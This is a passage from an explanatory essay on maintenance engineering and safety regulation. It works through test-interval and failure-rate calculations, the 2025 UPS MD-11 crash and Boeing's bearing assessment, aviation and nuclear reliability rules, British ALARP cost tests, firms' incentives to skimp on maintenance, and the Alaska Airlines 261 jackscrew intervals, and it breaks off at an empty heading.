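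A backup that nobody checks gradually stops being one. Suppose a standby pump fails at a constant rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the crew tests it every τ hours, repairing it at once if it has failed. A failed pump goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the pump is unavailable for a fraction λτ/2 of the time. If the main pump fails at a rate μ, the rate at which both are out of action together is

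$$\text{multiple failure rate} \approx \mu \cdot \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If the main pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and engineers test the standby pump every 1,000 hours, the pair fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they must test the standby pump every 200 hours. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is a 58% chance that it has already failed when the main pump stops.

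The pump's hazard rate is constant, so replacing it on a schedule would achieve no more than testing it. Testing helps by revealing failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The multiplication in the formula is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the same leak floods both pumps, or one pump's failure overloads the other, the pair can fail far more often than the formula predicts.

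### MSG-3, the airline standard

The Maintenance Steering Group's third document, MSG-3, dates from 1980. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators still use its successors to draw up the first maintenance schedule for a new type of aircraft. MSG-3 keeps the split between safety and cost and extends it to hidden failures. For each hidden failure, the analyst considers whether it could endanger the aircraft when combined with one more failure in a related or backup system.

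Engineers sort failures into five categories. Failures that the crew would notice are divided into those that affect safety, those that affect operations, and those that affect only cost. Hidden failures are divided by whether they affect safety. For the two safety categories, the analyst must consider every type of maintenance task, including combinations of tasks, and redesign is mandatory if none is effective. For the other three, the analyst can settle for a task that works and is worth its cost, or for no task.

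Engineers use a separate procedure for aircraft structure, because structural parts mostly fail through fatigue, corrosion or accidental damage and rarely have a function that a crew can test. They first identify the structural elements whose failure could destroy the aircraft, then schedule inspections to find damage before it becomes critical. This procedure also depends on correctly deciding which failures are dangerous.

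### The crash of UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS McDonnell Douglas MD-11 cargo plane tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed about 30 feet, hit buildings beyond the runway and burned. The crew of three and 12 people on the ground died.

An MD-11's wing engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the rear, two metal lugs join the pylon to the wing and together hold a single spherical bearing, a ball inside a steel ring called a race. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that began at a groove around the inside of the race and eventually split it in two. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs as well. A broken race can change how the lugs share the load, and both lugs failed on the accident flight.

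Boeing, which became responsible for the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known for years that the race could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the company assessed the problem. In 2002 an operator sent Boeing the first report, after finding a race broken in half and one lug bent. In September 2007 a repair company found another broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights.

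Aviation Week reports that Boeing's internal safety board reviewed the 2007 case and decided that it did not threaten safety, because a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. Boeing gave three reasons: its analysis indicated that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, the second lug would hold if the first failed, and mechanics looked at the assembly every 30 months and would notice a problem.

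In the decision diagram, a broken race is a hidden failure because the pilots cannot detect it. Mechanics also have trouble seeing it without removing the engine. Its classification therefore depended on whether a broken race and one further failure could bring down the aircraft. Boeing's answer relied on the second lug as a backup for the first. But the second lug was not an independent backup, because both lugs shared one bearing and a broken race could damage both.

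The other two reasons also look weak in hindsight. Aviation Week reports that after the crash UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three of them. Routine inspections were therefore not reliably catching the fault. On the aircraft that crashed, mechanics had last made the required visual inspections of the mount in October 2021. UPS's programme called for them every 72 months, compared with the 30 months in Boeing's argument.

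McDonnell Douglas seems to have taken bearing race failure more seriously in 1980. Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a company bulletin from that year called it a "safety of flight condition", and he was surprised that Boeing did not do the same in 2011.

Accounts differ on how the lugs were formally classified. Teresa Konopka, a former Boeing safety engineer, writes in AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* that they belonged to a lower category than "principal structural element", the label for parts whose fatigue failure could destroy the aircraft. Aviation Week reports that the pylon's supplier gave that label to the lugs but not to the bearing. The second account is more likely, since it fits the special inspection that the maintenance programme required for the lugs. On either account, the part that started the accident was in the less dangerous category.

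### The optional inspection and the longer interval

Because Boeing had classed the failure as no danger to flight, it told airlines about it in service letters, which are advisory, unlike airworthiness directives from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which are mandatory. The first letter, in 2008, recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove. A 2011 revision reported four broken races and described a new check for pieces of the race sticking out beyond the lugs. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs, and airlines could still fit the old type of bearing.

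Boeing put the new check into the MD-11 maintenance manual, which tells mechanics how to do a job. It never added the check to the federally approved maintenance schedule, which would have required airlines to do it, according to UPS's submission to the NTSB, as reported by Funk.

The lugs were also due for a more thorough inspection, using techniques that can find cracks too small to see. Boeing originally set the threshold for this inspection at 19,900 cycles, each cycle being one takeoff and landing. In 2014 it applied to the FAA to raise the threshold to 29,260 cycles, as part of a package covering 104 structural elements. According to Funk, the purpose was to let airlines do more of their major maintenance tasks at the same time, with less downtime. The FAA approved the change.

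The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles. Under the original threshold, mechanics should have inspected its lugs at least 1,143 cycles before the accident. Investigators have not said when the cracks began, so it is unknown whether mechanics would have found any.

The original threshold of 19,900 cycles was too long to protect against a broken bearing. Konopka lists five failures from before the application, all between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. When the FAA let MD-11s fly again in May 2026, it approved a plan under which operators replace the bearing every 4,000 cycles, about two thirds of the lowest age on Konopka's list.

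Grouping tasks to save downtime is good practice when a failure costs only money. For a safety item, grouping is acceptable only if the longest interval in the group still keeps the risk within its limit. Aviation Week reports that Boeing based its case for the longer threshold on a fatigue calculation from certification data. At a hearing in May 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told witnesses from Boeing and the FAA that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures", according to AVweb.

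RCM has a procedure for this, called age exploration. The U.S. Army Materiel Command describes it as starting with conservative intervals and adjusting them as operating experience comes in. Airlines have mostly used such experience to justify longer intervals, because equipment often lasts longer than its designers expected, but the MD-11's record supported a shorter one.

### The positions of the companies and the FAA

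UPS's defence is that it relied on Boeing. It reviewed both service letters and decided that no further action was necessary, because Boeing had said that the problem did not endanger flight and that existing inspections were sufficient. David Springer, a senior engineering director at UPS, testified that the airline relies on the manufacturer to judge what is safety-critical. A colleague, Shannon Deckard, said the airline would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs. UPS also said it had incorporated Boeing's revisions to the maintenance manual, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But Claims Journal (2026) reports that mechanics told investigators they had not known about the 2011 letter.

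The repair company, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, puts more of the responsibility on UPS's instructions. Its vice president, Chris Hentz, said that UPS required mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure. According to Funk, Hentz and UPS agree that Boeing's letter was contradictory, because Boeing wrote both that the existing inspection requirements were sufficient and that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted.

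Boeing's witnesses acknowledged that the company had misunderstood the risk, but could not explain how. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case. Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations there, said he did not understand how his predecessors had made their decision, and that today the company would report such cases to the FAA as potential safety matters.

FAA officials also admitted misunderstanding the risk. Melanie Violette, a technical adviser at the agency, testified that the crack found in a lug in 2007 "did not make its way" into Boeing's process for reporting safety concerns to the FAA, and that the decision might have been different if it had. Yet one of the reasons Boeing gave the FAA was an analysis of crack growth in the lug. That analysis may have dealt with a hypothetical crack, as fatigue studies often do.

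Investigators identified ten earlier failures of these bearings, but nobody had the whole history. Aviation Week reports that Boeing heard about seven and the FAA about four, with only two reported to both and one to neither. The FAA now receives about 4,000 reports a year from Boeing under this system, and between 50 and 100 of them lead to mandatory directives. Among that many reports, a case that the manufacturer has already marked as harmless is probably easy to overlook.

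### What is known about motive

On the evidence so far, Boeing and UPS both treated the bearing as an economic problem because Boeing had concluded that it was one. Investigators have published no evidence that anyone at Boeing believed the bearing was dangerous and concealed it, or that UPS turned down the extra check to save money. The longer inspection threshold does give some support to the view that the companies chose profit over safety, since its stated purpose was to reduce downtime.

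Pressure to cut costs could still have affected how hard anyone questioned that conclusion. Konopka offers a less sinister explanation, that engineers tend to inherit the classifications of older designs without re-examining them, but she also calls the failure to use the newer data a mystery that the NTSB may never solve. The hearing was not designed to settle the matter, as Homendy (2026) ruled out questions about fault and legal liability in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*.

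The NTSB had not published its final report by early December 2026. Funk wrote in July that it might appear late in the year or early in 2027.

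## How safety rules set a limit on acceptable failure

RCM requires a maintenance task that reduces the risk of a dangerous failure to an acceptable level, but Nowlan and Heap's diagram does not specify that level. If every operator chose its own, the one with the least money could choose the loosest. Regulators therefore either publish a number or prescribe how an operator must set one. The aviation number is stated without reference to cost, whereas British safety law explicitly takes cost into account.

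### The limit of one in a billion flight hours

An airliner's designers must show the FAA that its systems meet limits that get stricter as the effects of failure get worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with this rule, applies the limits to *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that can result from one failure or several together.

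| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The regulation requires a catastrophic condition to be "extremely improbable", which means that engineers don't expect it to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, flies 90 million hours in total. If the probability of the condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the chance that it ever occurs in that fleet is about 9%.

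The numerical limit on catastrophic failures in aircraft systems comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British aviation officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values.

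The limit is therefore an accident rate from the 1960s, reduced tenfold to allow for other causes and then divided by 100, a guess at the number of catastrophic conditions on an aircraft. Nobody derived it from the cost of saving another life. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the intended total threefold. The FAA defends the limit on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also applies the number loosely, and may accept a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to justify a finer distinction. A calculated rate within the limit is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

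### Why redundancy carries most of the burden

In the earlier worked example, a crew would have had to replace a single part every 32 hours to reach 10⁻⁹, and its own mistakes would still have kept it from succeeding. The FAA instead tells designers to assume that any single component will fail in flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Designers therefore apply the 10⁻⁹ limit almost entirely to conditions that involve several failures at once.

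Suppose an aircraft has two independent control channels, each failing at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and both are working at takeoff. On a five-hour flight, each has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour. Ordinary engineering can readily produce a channel that lasts 100,000 hours on average, and two such channels together meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is 10,000 times stricter than either could meet alone.

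The failures must be independent, as with the two pumps in the previous section. If one channel failure in a thousand also disables the other channel, the aircraft loses both at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times the limit. The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and maintenance errors. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both channels during one visit can undo the benefit of having two.

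Separate rules cover the airframe, since a wing has no backup. They rely heavily on *damage tolerance*, in which engineers assume that a crack exists, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule inspections to find it while the structure can still carry its loads. The earlier example of inspecting for a slowly growing crack follows this reasoning. So did the argument about the MD-11's lugs, which is why it concerned crack growth and inspection thresholds rather than a failure rate per hour. Such a schedule protects only against the kinds of damage that the engineers considered. For structural parts within aircraft systems, the FAA generally does not accept damage tolerance alone as proof that a part cannot fail, because parts can break for other reasons.

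### From a failure rate to a compulsory inspection

The calculation for the two control channels assumed that both were working at takeoff. If one can fail without anyone noticing, the aircraft may fly for months with no backup. The FAA wants designers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, for example with a warning light or an automatic test at power-up. It considers periodic checks by mechanics second best.

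For a significant hidden failure that remains, one method the FAA accepts is to keep its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. If one further failure would then cause a catastrophe, that second failure must have a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour or less, so that the product is no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the second failure's rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of the hidden failure must be no more than 1/10,000.

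These limits set the maximum inspection interval. A backup valve that fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour must be inspected at least every 10,000 hours in the first case, and every 1,000 hours in the second, where the primary component is ten times less reliable.

If the safety case depends on such a check, and the check goes beyond basic servicing, it can become a *certification maintenance requirement*. The manufacturer must then list it among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which airlines have to follow. The extra check of the MD-11's bearing was not a certification maintenance requirement. The FAA allows small adjustments to the intervals between required checks, and short-term extensions in exceptional cases, because the probabilities used to set the intervals are uncertain.

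The FAA also allows longer intervals between checks where frequent checks could do harm. Some checks would require mechanics to take apart complicated equipment beside the runway, which adds cost and makes them more likely to reassemble it incorrectly. The FAA considers it safer to wait longer and do these checks in a maintenance facility.

### When more testing makes protection worse

Engineers can calculate the point at which testing standby equipment starts to do harm. A reactor's emergency pump, for example, sits idle until it is needed. Suppose it fails at a constant rate λ while idle, the crew tests it every τ hours, and each test puts it out of service for δ hours.

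Hidden failures keep the pump out of action for a fraction λτ/2 of the time, as in the previous section. Each test takes away another δ hours in every τ, a fraction δ/τ. Adding the two gives the average unavailability, the share of the time in which the pump would not start:

$$U(\tau) \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} + \frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

The approximation is good as long as failures are rare within one interval and the test is short compared with it. The derivative, λ/2 − δ/τ², is zero at

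$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\lambda}}, \qquad U(\tau^*) \approx \sqrt{2\lambda\delta}$$

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and δ = 2 hours, the best interval is about 632 hours, just under four weeks.

| Test interval | Lost to hidden failures | Lost to testing | Total unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.05% | 2.00% | 2.05% |
| 200 hours | 0.10% | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| 632 hours | 0.316% | 0.316% | 0.632% |
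| 2,000 hours | 1.00% | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.40% |

Testing the pump every 200 hours takes ten times as much work as testing it every 2,000 hours and gives the same protection. The formula contains no prices, so 632 hours would be the best interval even if tests were free.

The standby pump in the previous section had the same failure rate, and testing it every 200 hours appeared to limit the rate at which both pumps were out of action to 10⁻⁷ per hour. But that calculation assumed that a test takes no time. If each test leaves the main pump without a backup for two hours, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and no test interval can bring it below 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. To reach 10⁻⁷, engineers would have to shorten the test to three minutes and repeat it every 100 hours, or add a third pump.

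Mistakes during testing also make a pump slightly less available. If a mechanic forgets to reopen a valve after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next test, the pump's unavailability rises by 0.1 percentage points, however often it is tested.

#### The US Maintenance Rule

US nuclear plants are legally required to balance preventing failures against the time that equipment spends out of service for monitoring and maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published this requirement in 1991 as part of the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) gives the rule's text and history. The rule requires each operator to set goals that reflect the equipment's importance to safety, rather than fixing a failure rate. The operator must monitor the equipment against these goals unless it has shown that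 preventive maintenance is keeping the equipment in working order. It must evaluate the results at least once every refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between evaluations, and adjust its maintenance where necessary to maintain the balance.

NRC inspectors check how plants strike this balance. The idea took time to reach the people doing the work. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a handbook from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, still described it as new eleven years after the rule appeared.

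Average unavailability can also hide bad timing. If a crew takes both of a plant's emergency pumps apart for the same two hours, the plant has no emergency pump during that time, although each pump's yearly average is the same as if the crew had serviced them a week apart. By July 1998, NRC inspectors had visited every US nuclear plant and found cases where operators started maintenance without first assessing the risk. In some of those cases, the maintenance had raised the risk significantly. In 1999 the NRC made the assessment mandatory.

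The rule also covers equipment that has no safety function but whose failure could disable safety equipment or force an emergency reactor shutdown. This gives some protection against the kind of mistake Boeing made with the MD-11's bearing, though someone still has to recognise that the failure could have these effects.

### How British law weighs cost against risk

The central standard of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main British law on workplace safety, is that employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A risk that meets this standard is called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, takes the meaning of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the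 risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

In an ordinary cost-benefit test, a precaution goes ahead if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the operator must take the precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, expresses this as a ratio. An operator may leave out a measure if

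$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

HSE has no fixed formula for the factor, but its inspectors have used rules of thumb from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They put the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Most decisions don't need the factor, because HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice where it exists. HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the sole argument, or as a reason to weaken existing standards.

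To compare the two sides in money, an analyst needs a *value of preventing a fatality*. This is a price for many small reductions in risk, not for the life of an identified person. If a measure reduces the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million people, it prevents one death on average. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters, £1,694,000, is the human cost, and the remaining £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output.

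#### A worked decision

Suppose the earlier wearing part, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 10,000 hours, runs for 8,000 hours a year, a planned replacement costs £1,000 and every failure kills one worker. The operator currently replaces the part every 1,000 hours.

| Change in interval | Extra cost per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value of benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 316 hours | £17,300 | 0.0072 | £16,300 | 1.06 |
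| 316 to 100 hours | £54,700 | 0.00072 | £1,630 | 34 |

The first change narrowly fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP requires it if these are the only options, because its cost is well below three times its benefit. The second change's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit under any of HSE's rules of thumb. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* reduces the cost of a change by what the operator saves through avoided breakdowns, but even at £10,000 per breakdown, the first change saves only £72 a year.

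The answer also depends on which options the operator compares. Replacing the part every 419 hours would prevent over 90% of the deaths that the 316-hour schedule prevents, for less than two thirds of the extra cost. Shortening the interval further, from 419 hours to 316, costs about 4.5 times its benefit.

If the operator can choose any interval, it should keep shortening it until the last small reduction costs exactly k times its benefit, where k is the disproportion factor. With c_p for the price of a replacement, V for the value of preventing a fatality and one death per failure, this happens at about

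$$T = \eta\left(\frac{c_p}{2kV}\right)^{1/3}$$

| Disproportion factor | Replacement interval | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit test) | 604 hours | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 419 hours | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 281 hours | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

ALARP therefore still leads to a failure rate, which changes with the price of the part. This reverses the reasoning behind the implied failure penalty, because the law sets the penalty and the failure rate follows from it.

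Timing also affects the calculation. In its guidance, HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, because it assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer. A safety benefit 30 years away therefore counts for 64% of its value, compared with 36% for a cost.

### The argument over limits and cost tests

An operator must spend whatever it takes to meet a fixed limit, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. If a regulator set a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the part in the worked decision, the operator would have to move from 316 hours to 100, at a cost of about £76 million for each death prevented. At a site where £2.3 million is enough to prevent a death, the same money would prevent more than 30. A fixed limit can also be too lax, because an operator that already meets it has no reason to make a cheap improvement that ALARP would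 require.

The case for a limit is that it gives people near the machine the same protection regardless of the operator's wealth or the part's price. An inspector can also check a calculated failure rate against the limit without debating the monetary value of a life.

Cost tests are sensitive to probabilities that nobody knows well. HSE gives the example of spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people, which it calls obviously proportionate. At its current figure per death, 150 deaths amount to about £340 million. Counting only the deaths, and with a disproportion factor of 10, the spending is grossly disproportionate if it reduces the chance of an explosion by less than about one in 3,400. The operator of a plant that has never had an explosion can't tell from the plant's own records whether the reduction would be that small. HSE recognises that operators often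 have limited information about accident frequency, and asks them to vary their assumptions, particularly when using the calculation to show that they need do no more.

The price put on a life is disputed. HSE acknowledges "considerable uncertainties" in its estimates, and some people object to any price when the operator keeps the savings and the workers bear the risk. In the worked decision, tripling the price shortens the interval from 604 hours to 419, so someone who thinks the official price is a third of what it should be would choose the same schedule as someone who accepts it but applies a disproportion factor of 3.

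In Britain, recent criticism has mostly been that ALARP is too strict in practice. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found that the way people interpret ALARP encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Nuclear Engineering International quotes British criticism that it sometimes works as "a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels", even where the benefits are negligible. HSE lists as a fallacy the belief that ALARP means continually raising standards, so the two sides disagree less about the principle than about how people apply it.

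The legal basis is also less settled than HSE's guidance suggests. The lawyer Nail (2025) recalls in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that in 2011 the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. The government now plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In May 2026 the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, which 39 Essex Chambers expects to enact the taskforce's recommendations (*The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, 2026).

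The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers fixed numerical criteria too rigid for reactor design and its open-ended standard for radiation doses too vague. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two proposals from 1 July 2026. One would let companies propose alternatives to the fixed criteria, many of which the NRC says reflect the knowledge and technology of the time when it wrote them. The other would replace the radiation standard, "as low as is reasonably achievable", with explicit dose limits. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes the agency as saying that the open-ended standard can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit".

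A fixed limit depends on uncertain probabilities almost as much as a cost test does. An operator that overestimates the life of a part will believe it has met a 10⁻⁷ limit when it has not, and will also underestimate the benefit of a shorter maintenance interval under ALARP. The aviation rule against catastrophic single failures is less vulnerable to this error, because designers must assume that the part will fail, however reliable they think it is. They still have to predict the consequences of that failure correctly, which Boeing failed to do when it relied on the MD-11's second lug.

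## Why a firm may count failure as cheaper than society does

In the age-replacement model, a cost-minimising operator's schedule depends on the failure penalty, which the operator chooses. The operator may leave out losses that fall on other people or that it expects never to pay. It can then calculate the cheapest interval correctly and still service its equipment far less often than people living nearby would want.

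### Harm to outsiders and limited assets

Suppose the wearing part from the earlier examples, with a shape of 3 and a scale of 10,000 hours, costs €1,000 to replace. A failure costs the operator €10,000 in repairs and lost output, and does another €990,000 of damage to the neighbours. Economists call the neighbours' loss an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. If the operator doesn't have to pay for that loss, its cheapest replacement interval is 3,825 hours, whereas an operator that counted the whole €1 million would replace the part every 794 hours.

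Over 10,000 running hours, the longer interval saves the operator about €8,700 but adds about €137,000 to the neighbours' expected damage. The neighbours would be better off paying for the servicing themselves, but they probably don't know that the part exists.

Courts can make the operator bear its neighbours' losses by ordering it to compensate them, but it can't pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed the incentives of parties that cannot fully pay the damages they owe, and considered the problem realistic for firms as well as individuals. If the operator here has assets of €200,000, it can lose no more than that, so its cheapest interval is 1,360 hours and the part fails about three times as often as it would if the operator could pay in full.

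Beyond that point, the operator has no financial reason to care how bad the accident is. If the same part could do €100 million of damage, the interval calculated from every loss would shrink to 171 hours. The operator would stay at 1,360 hours, because it would still have only €200,000 to lose. Owners can deliberately limit what they could lose by moving hazardous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

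A regulator can respond by requiring a minimum level of assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that either rule can also keep some parties with few assets out of a business, which may be undesirable.

### Insurance that does not track maintenance

Compulsory insurance compensates the neighbours, but its effect on maintenance depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the insurer covers the full €990,000, knows the replacement interval and charges exactly the expected claims. The premium per 10,000 hours is then about €142,800 if the replacement interval is 3,825 hours and €6,200 if it is 794 hours. The operator can spend €8,700 on servicing to save more than €136,000 in premiums.

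If the insurer charges every operator the same premium, an operator saves nothing on insurance by shortening the interval, and the cheapest interval is 3,825 hours again. A deductible, the first part of each claim that the operator pays itself, restores some of the incentive to shorten the interval. Shavell concludes more generally that compulsory insurance tends to improve the effort to reduce risk when insurers can observe that effort, and to weaken it when they cannot.

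| Operator's position | Most that a failure can cost it | Cheapest interval | Failures per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable for outside damage | €10,000 | 3,825 hours | 1.44 |
| Flat-rate insurance, €50,000 deductible | €60,000 | 2,040 hours | 0.42 |
| Liable, with assets of €200,000 | €200,000 | 1,360 hours | 0.18 |
| Liable and able to pay in full | €1,000,000 | 794 hours | 0.06 |

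An insurer can easily ask for a copy of the maintenance schedule. Finding out whether a mechanic did the work properly is much harder.

### High discount rates and short tenure

Even a firm that expects to pay for all the damage may give it too little weight if the failure is a long way off. Suppose a utility can spend €300,000 now to refurbish a tower that will otherwise fail in 15 years and cost it €1 million. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, which HSE uses for costs, the future loss is equivalent to €597,000 today, so the work is worthwhile. At 12%, a return that investors might demand, the loss is equivalent to only €183,000, and the firm doesn't refurbish the tower.

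Discounting hardly affects the schedule for a part that wears out within months, because the servicing and the failures it prevents happen close together. It matters much more for bridges, pipelines and power lines, where decades can pass between neglect and failure.

How long a manager stays in the job can matter more than the firm's discount rate. Suppose a component is 15 years old and has a Weibull lifetime with a shape of 3 and a scale of 30 years. Replacing it costs €150,000 and a failure costs €1 million. It has an 8.7% chance of failing in the next three years, compared with 0.1% for a new one, so waiting three years adds about €86,000 in expected losses. For an owner who replaces such components every 15 years and discounts at 5%, delaying this and every later replacement by three years saves only about €39,000, so the owner should replace it now. A manager who will leave in three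 years, and whose bonus depends on the accounts until then, saves the full €150,000 by leaving the replacement to a successor, which is more than the €86,000 in expected losses.

### Visible savings and invisible risks

A firm that stretches a maintenance interval sees the saving in its next accounts, but it may never see the added risk. Suppose it runs ten of the wearing parts for 8,000 hours a year each and extends the replacement interval from 316 hours to 1,000. It saves about €173,000 a year. The failure rate of each part rises tenfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the firm still has a 67% chance of going five years without a failure, compared with 96% under the old schedule.

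Two out of three managers who make this change can therefore report five years of savings and a perfect safety record. They may honestly conclude that the old interval was wasteful, and Nowlan and Heap's work on airlines shows that old intervals often were. An insurer that looks only at past claims has the same difficulty telling a careful operator from a lucky one.

### What makes failure expensive for the firm

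Other costs push the operator's penalty back up. If the operator loses €190,000 in profit because customers leave after an accident, the penalty in the example rises from €10,000 to €200,000 and the cheapest interval falls from 3,825 hours to 1,360, even without a lawsuit. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, lists lower insurance premiums, lower wages and higher ticket prices among the possible rewards for a safe airline, and notes that passengers, staff and insurers all have strong reasons to punish an unsafe one.

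Customers can avoid an unsafe airline only if they can tell that it is unsafe. In September 1998, a US Defense Department team assessed Alaska Airlines as a possible military carrier and concluded that its maintenance management exceeded the department's standards. Sixteen months later, one of the airline's aircraft crashed because of poor maintenance, according to NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). A firm also cannot lose more reputation than it has, and a company already close to bankruptcy has little left to protect.

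Licensing can discourage inadequate maintenance before anything fails. In the first example, the operator saves about €7,000 a year per machine by using the 3,825-hour interval instead of the 794-hour one. If an inspector has a one in ten chance each year of discovering this and shutting the machine down, at a cost to the operator of €100,000, the expected loss is €10,000 a year, which is more than the saving. This works even for failures that almost never happen, because the inspector checks the maintenance rather than the accident record. It requires a regulator that has enough inspectors and hasn't itself approved the longer interval.

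Under criminal law, prosecutors can charge a firm that has no money left, and they can charge its managers personally. But they usually have to prove that somebody was at fault, which is difficult when a dozen people each made a small, defensible decision over fifteen years.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. The aircraft's *jackscrew*, a long steel screw turning inside a bronze nut, controlled the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The nut's threads had worn so thin that the screw stripped them, and no other part of the aircraft could hold the stabiliser in place.

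To protect the nut, mechanics greased the screw and, less often, measured the "end play", the movement between screw and nut that grows as the threads wear. Between 1985 and 1996 the airline lengthened the intervals for both tasks.

| Year | Greasing interval | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
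| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

The greasing interval was briefly 500 flight hours in 1987, and by 1996 it was five times as long. Setting the interval in months instead of flight hours also mattered, because threads wear with use. The last extension of the end-play check added only four months, but the airline was flying its aircraft more hours per month, so the flight hours between checks rose by about half. Alaska was the only US airline with no limit on flight hours for either task.

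#### What investigators established

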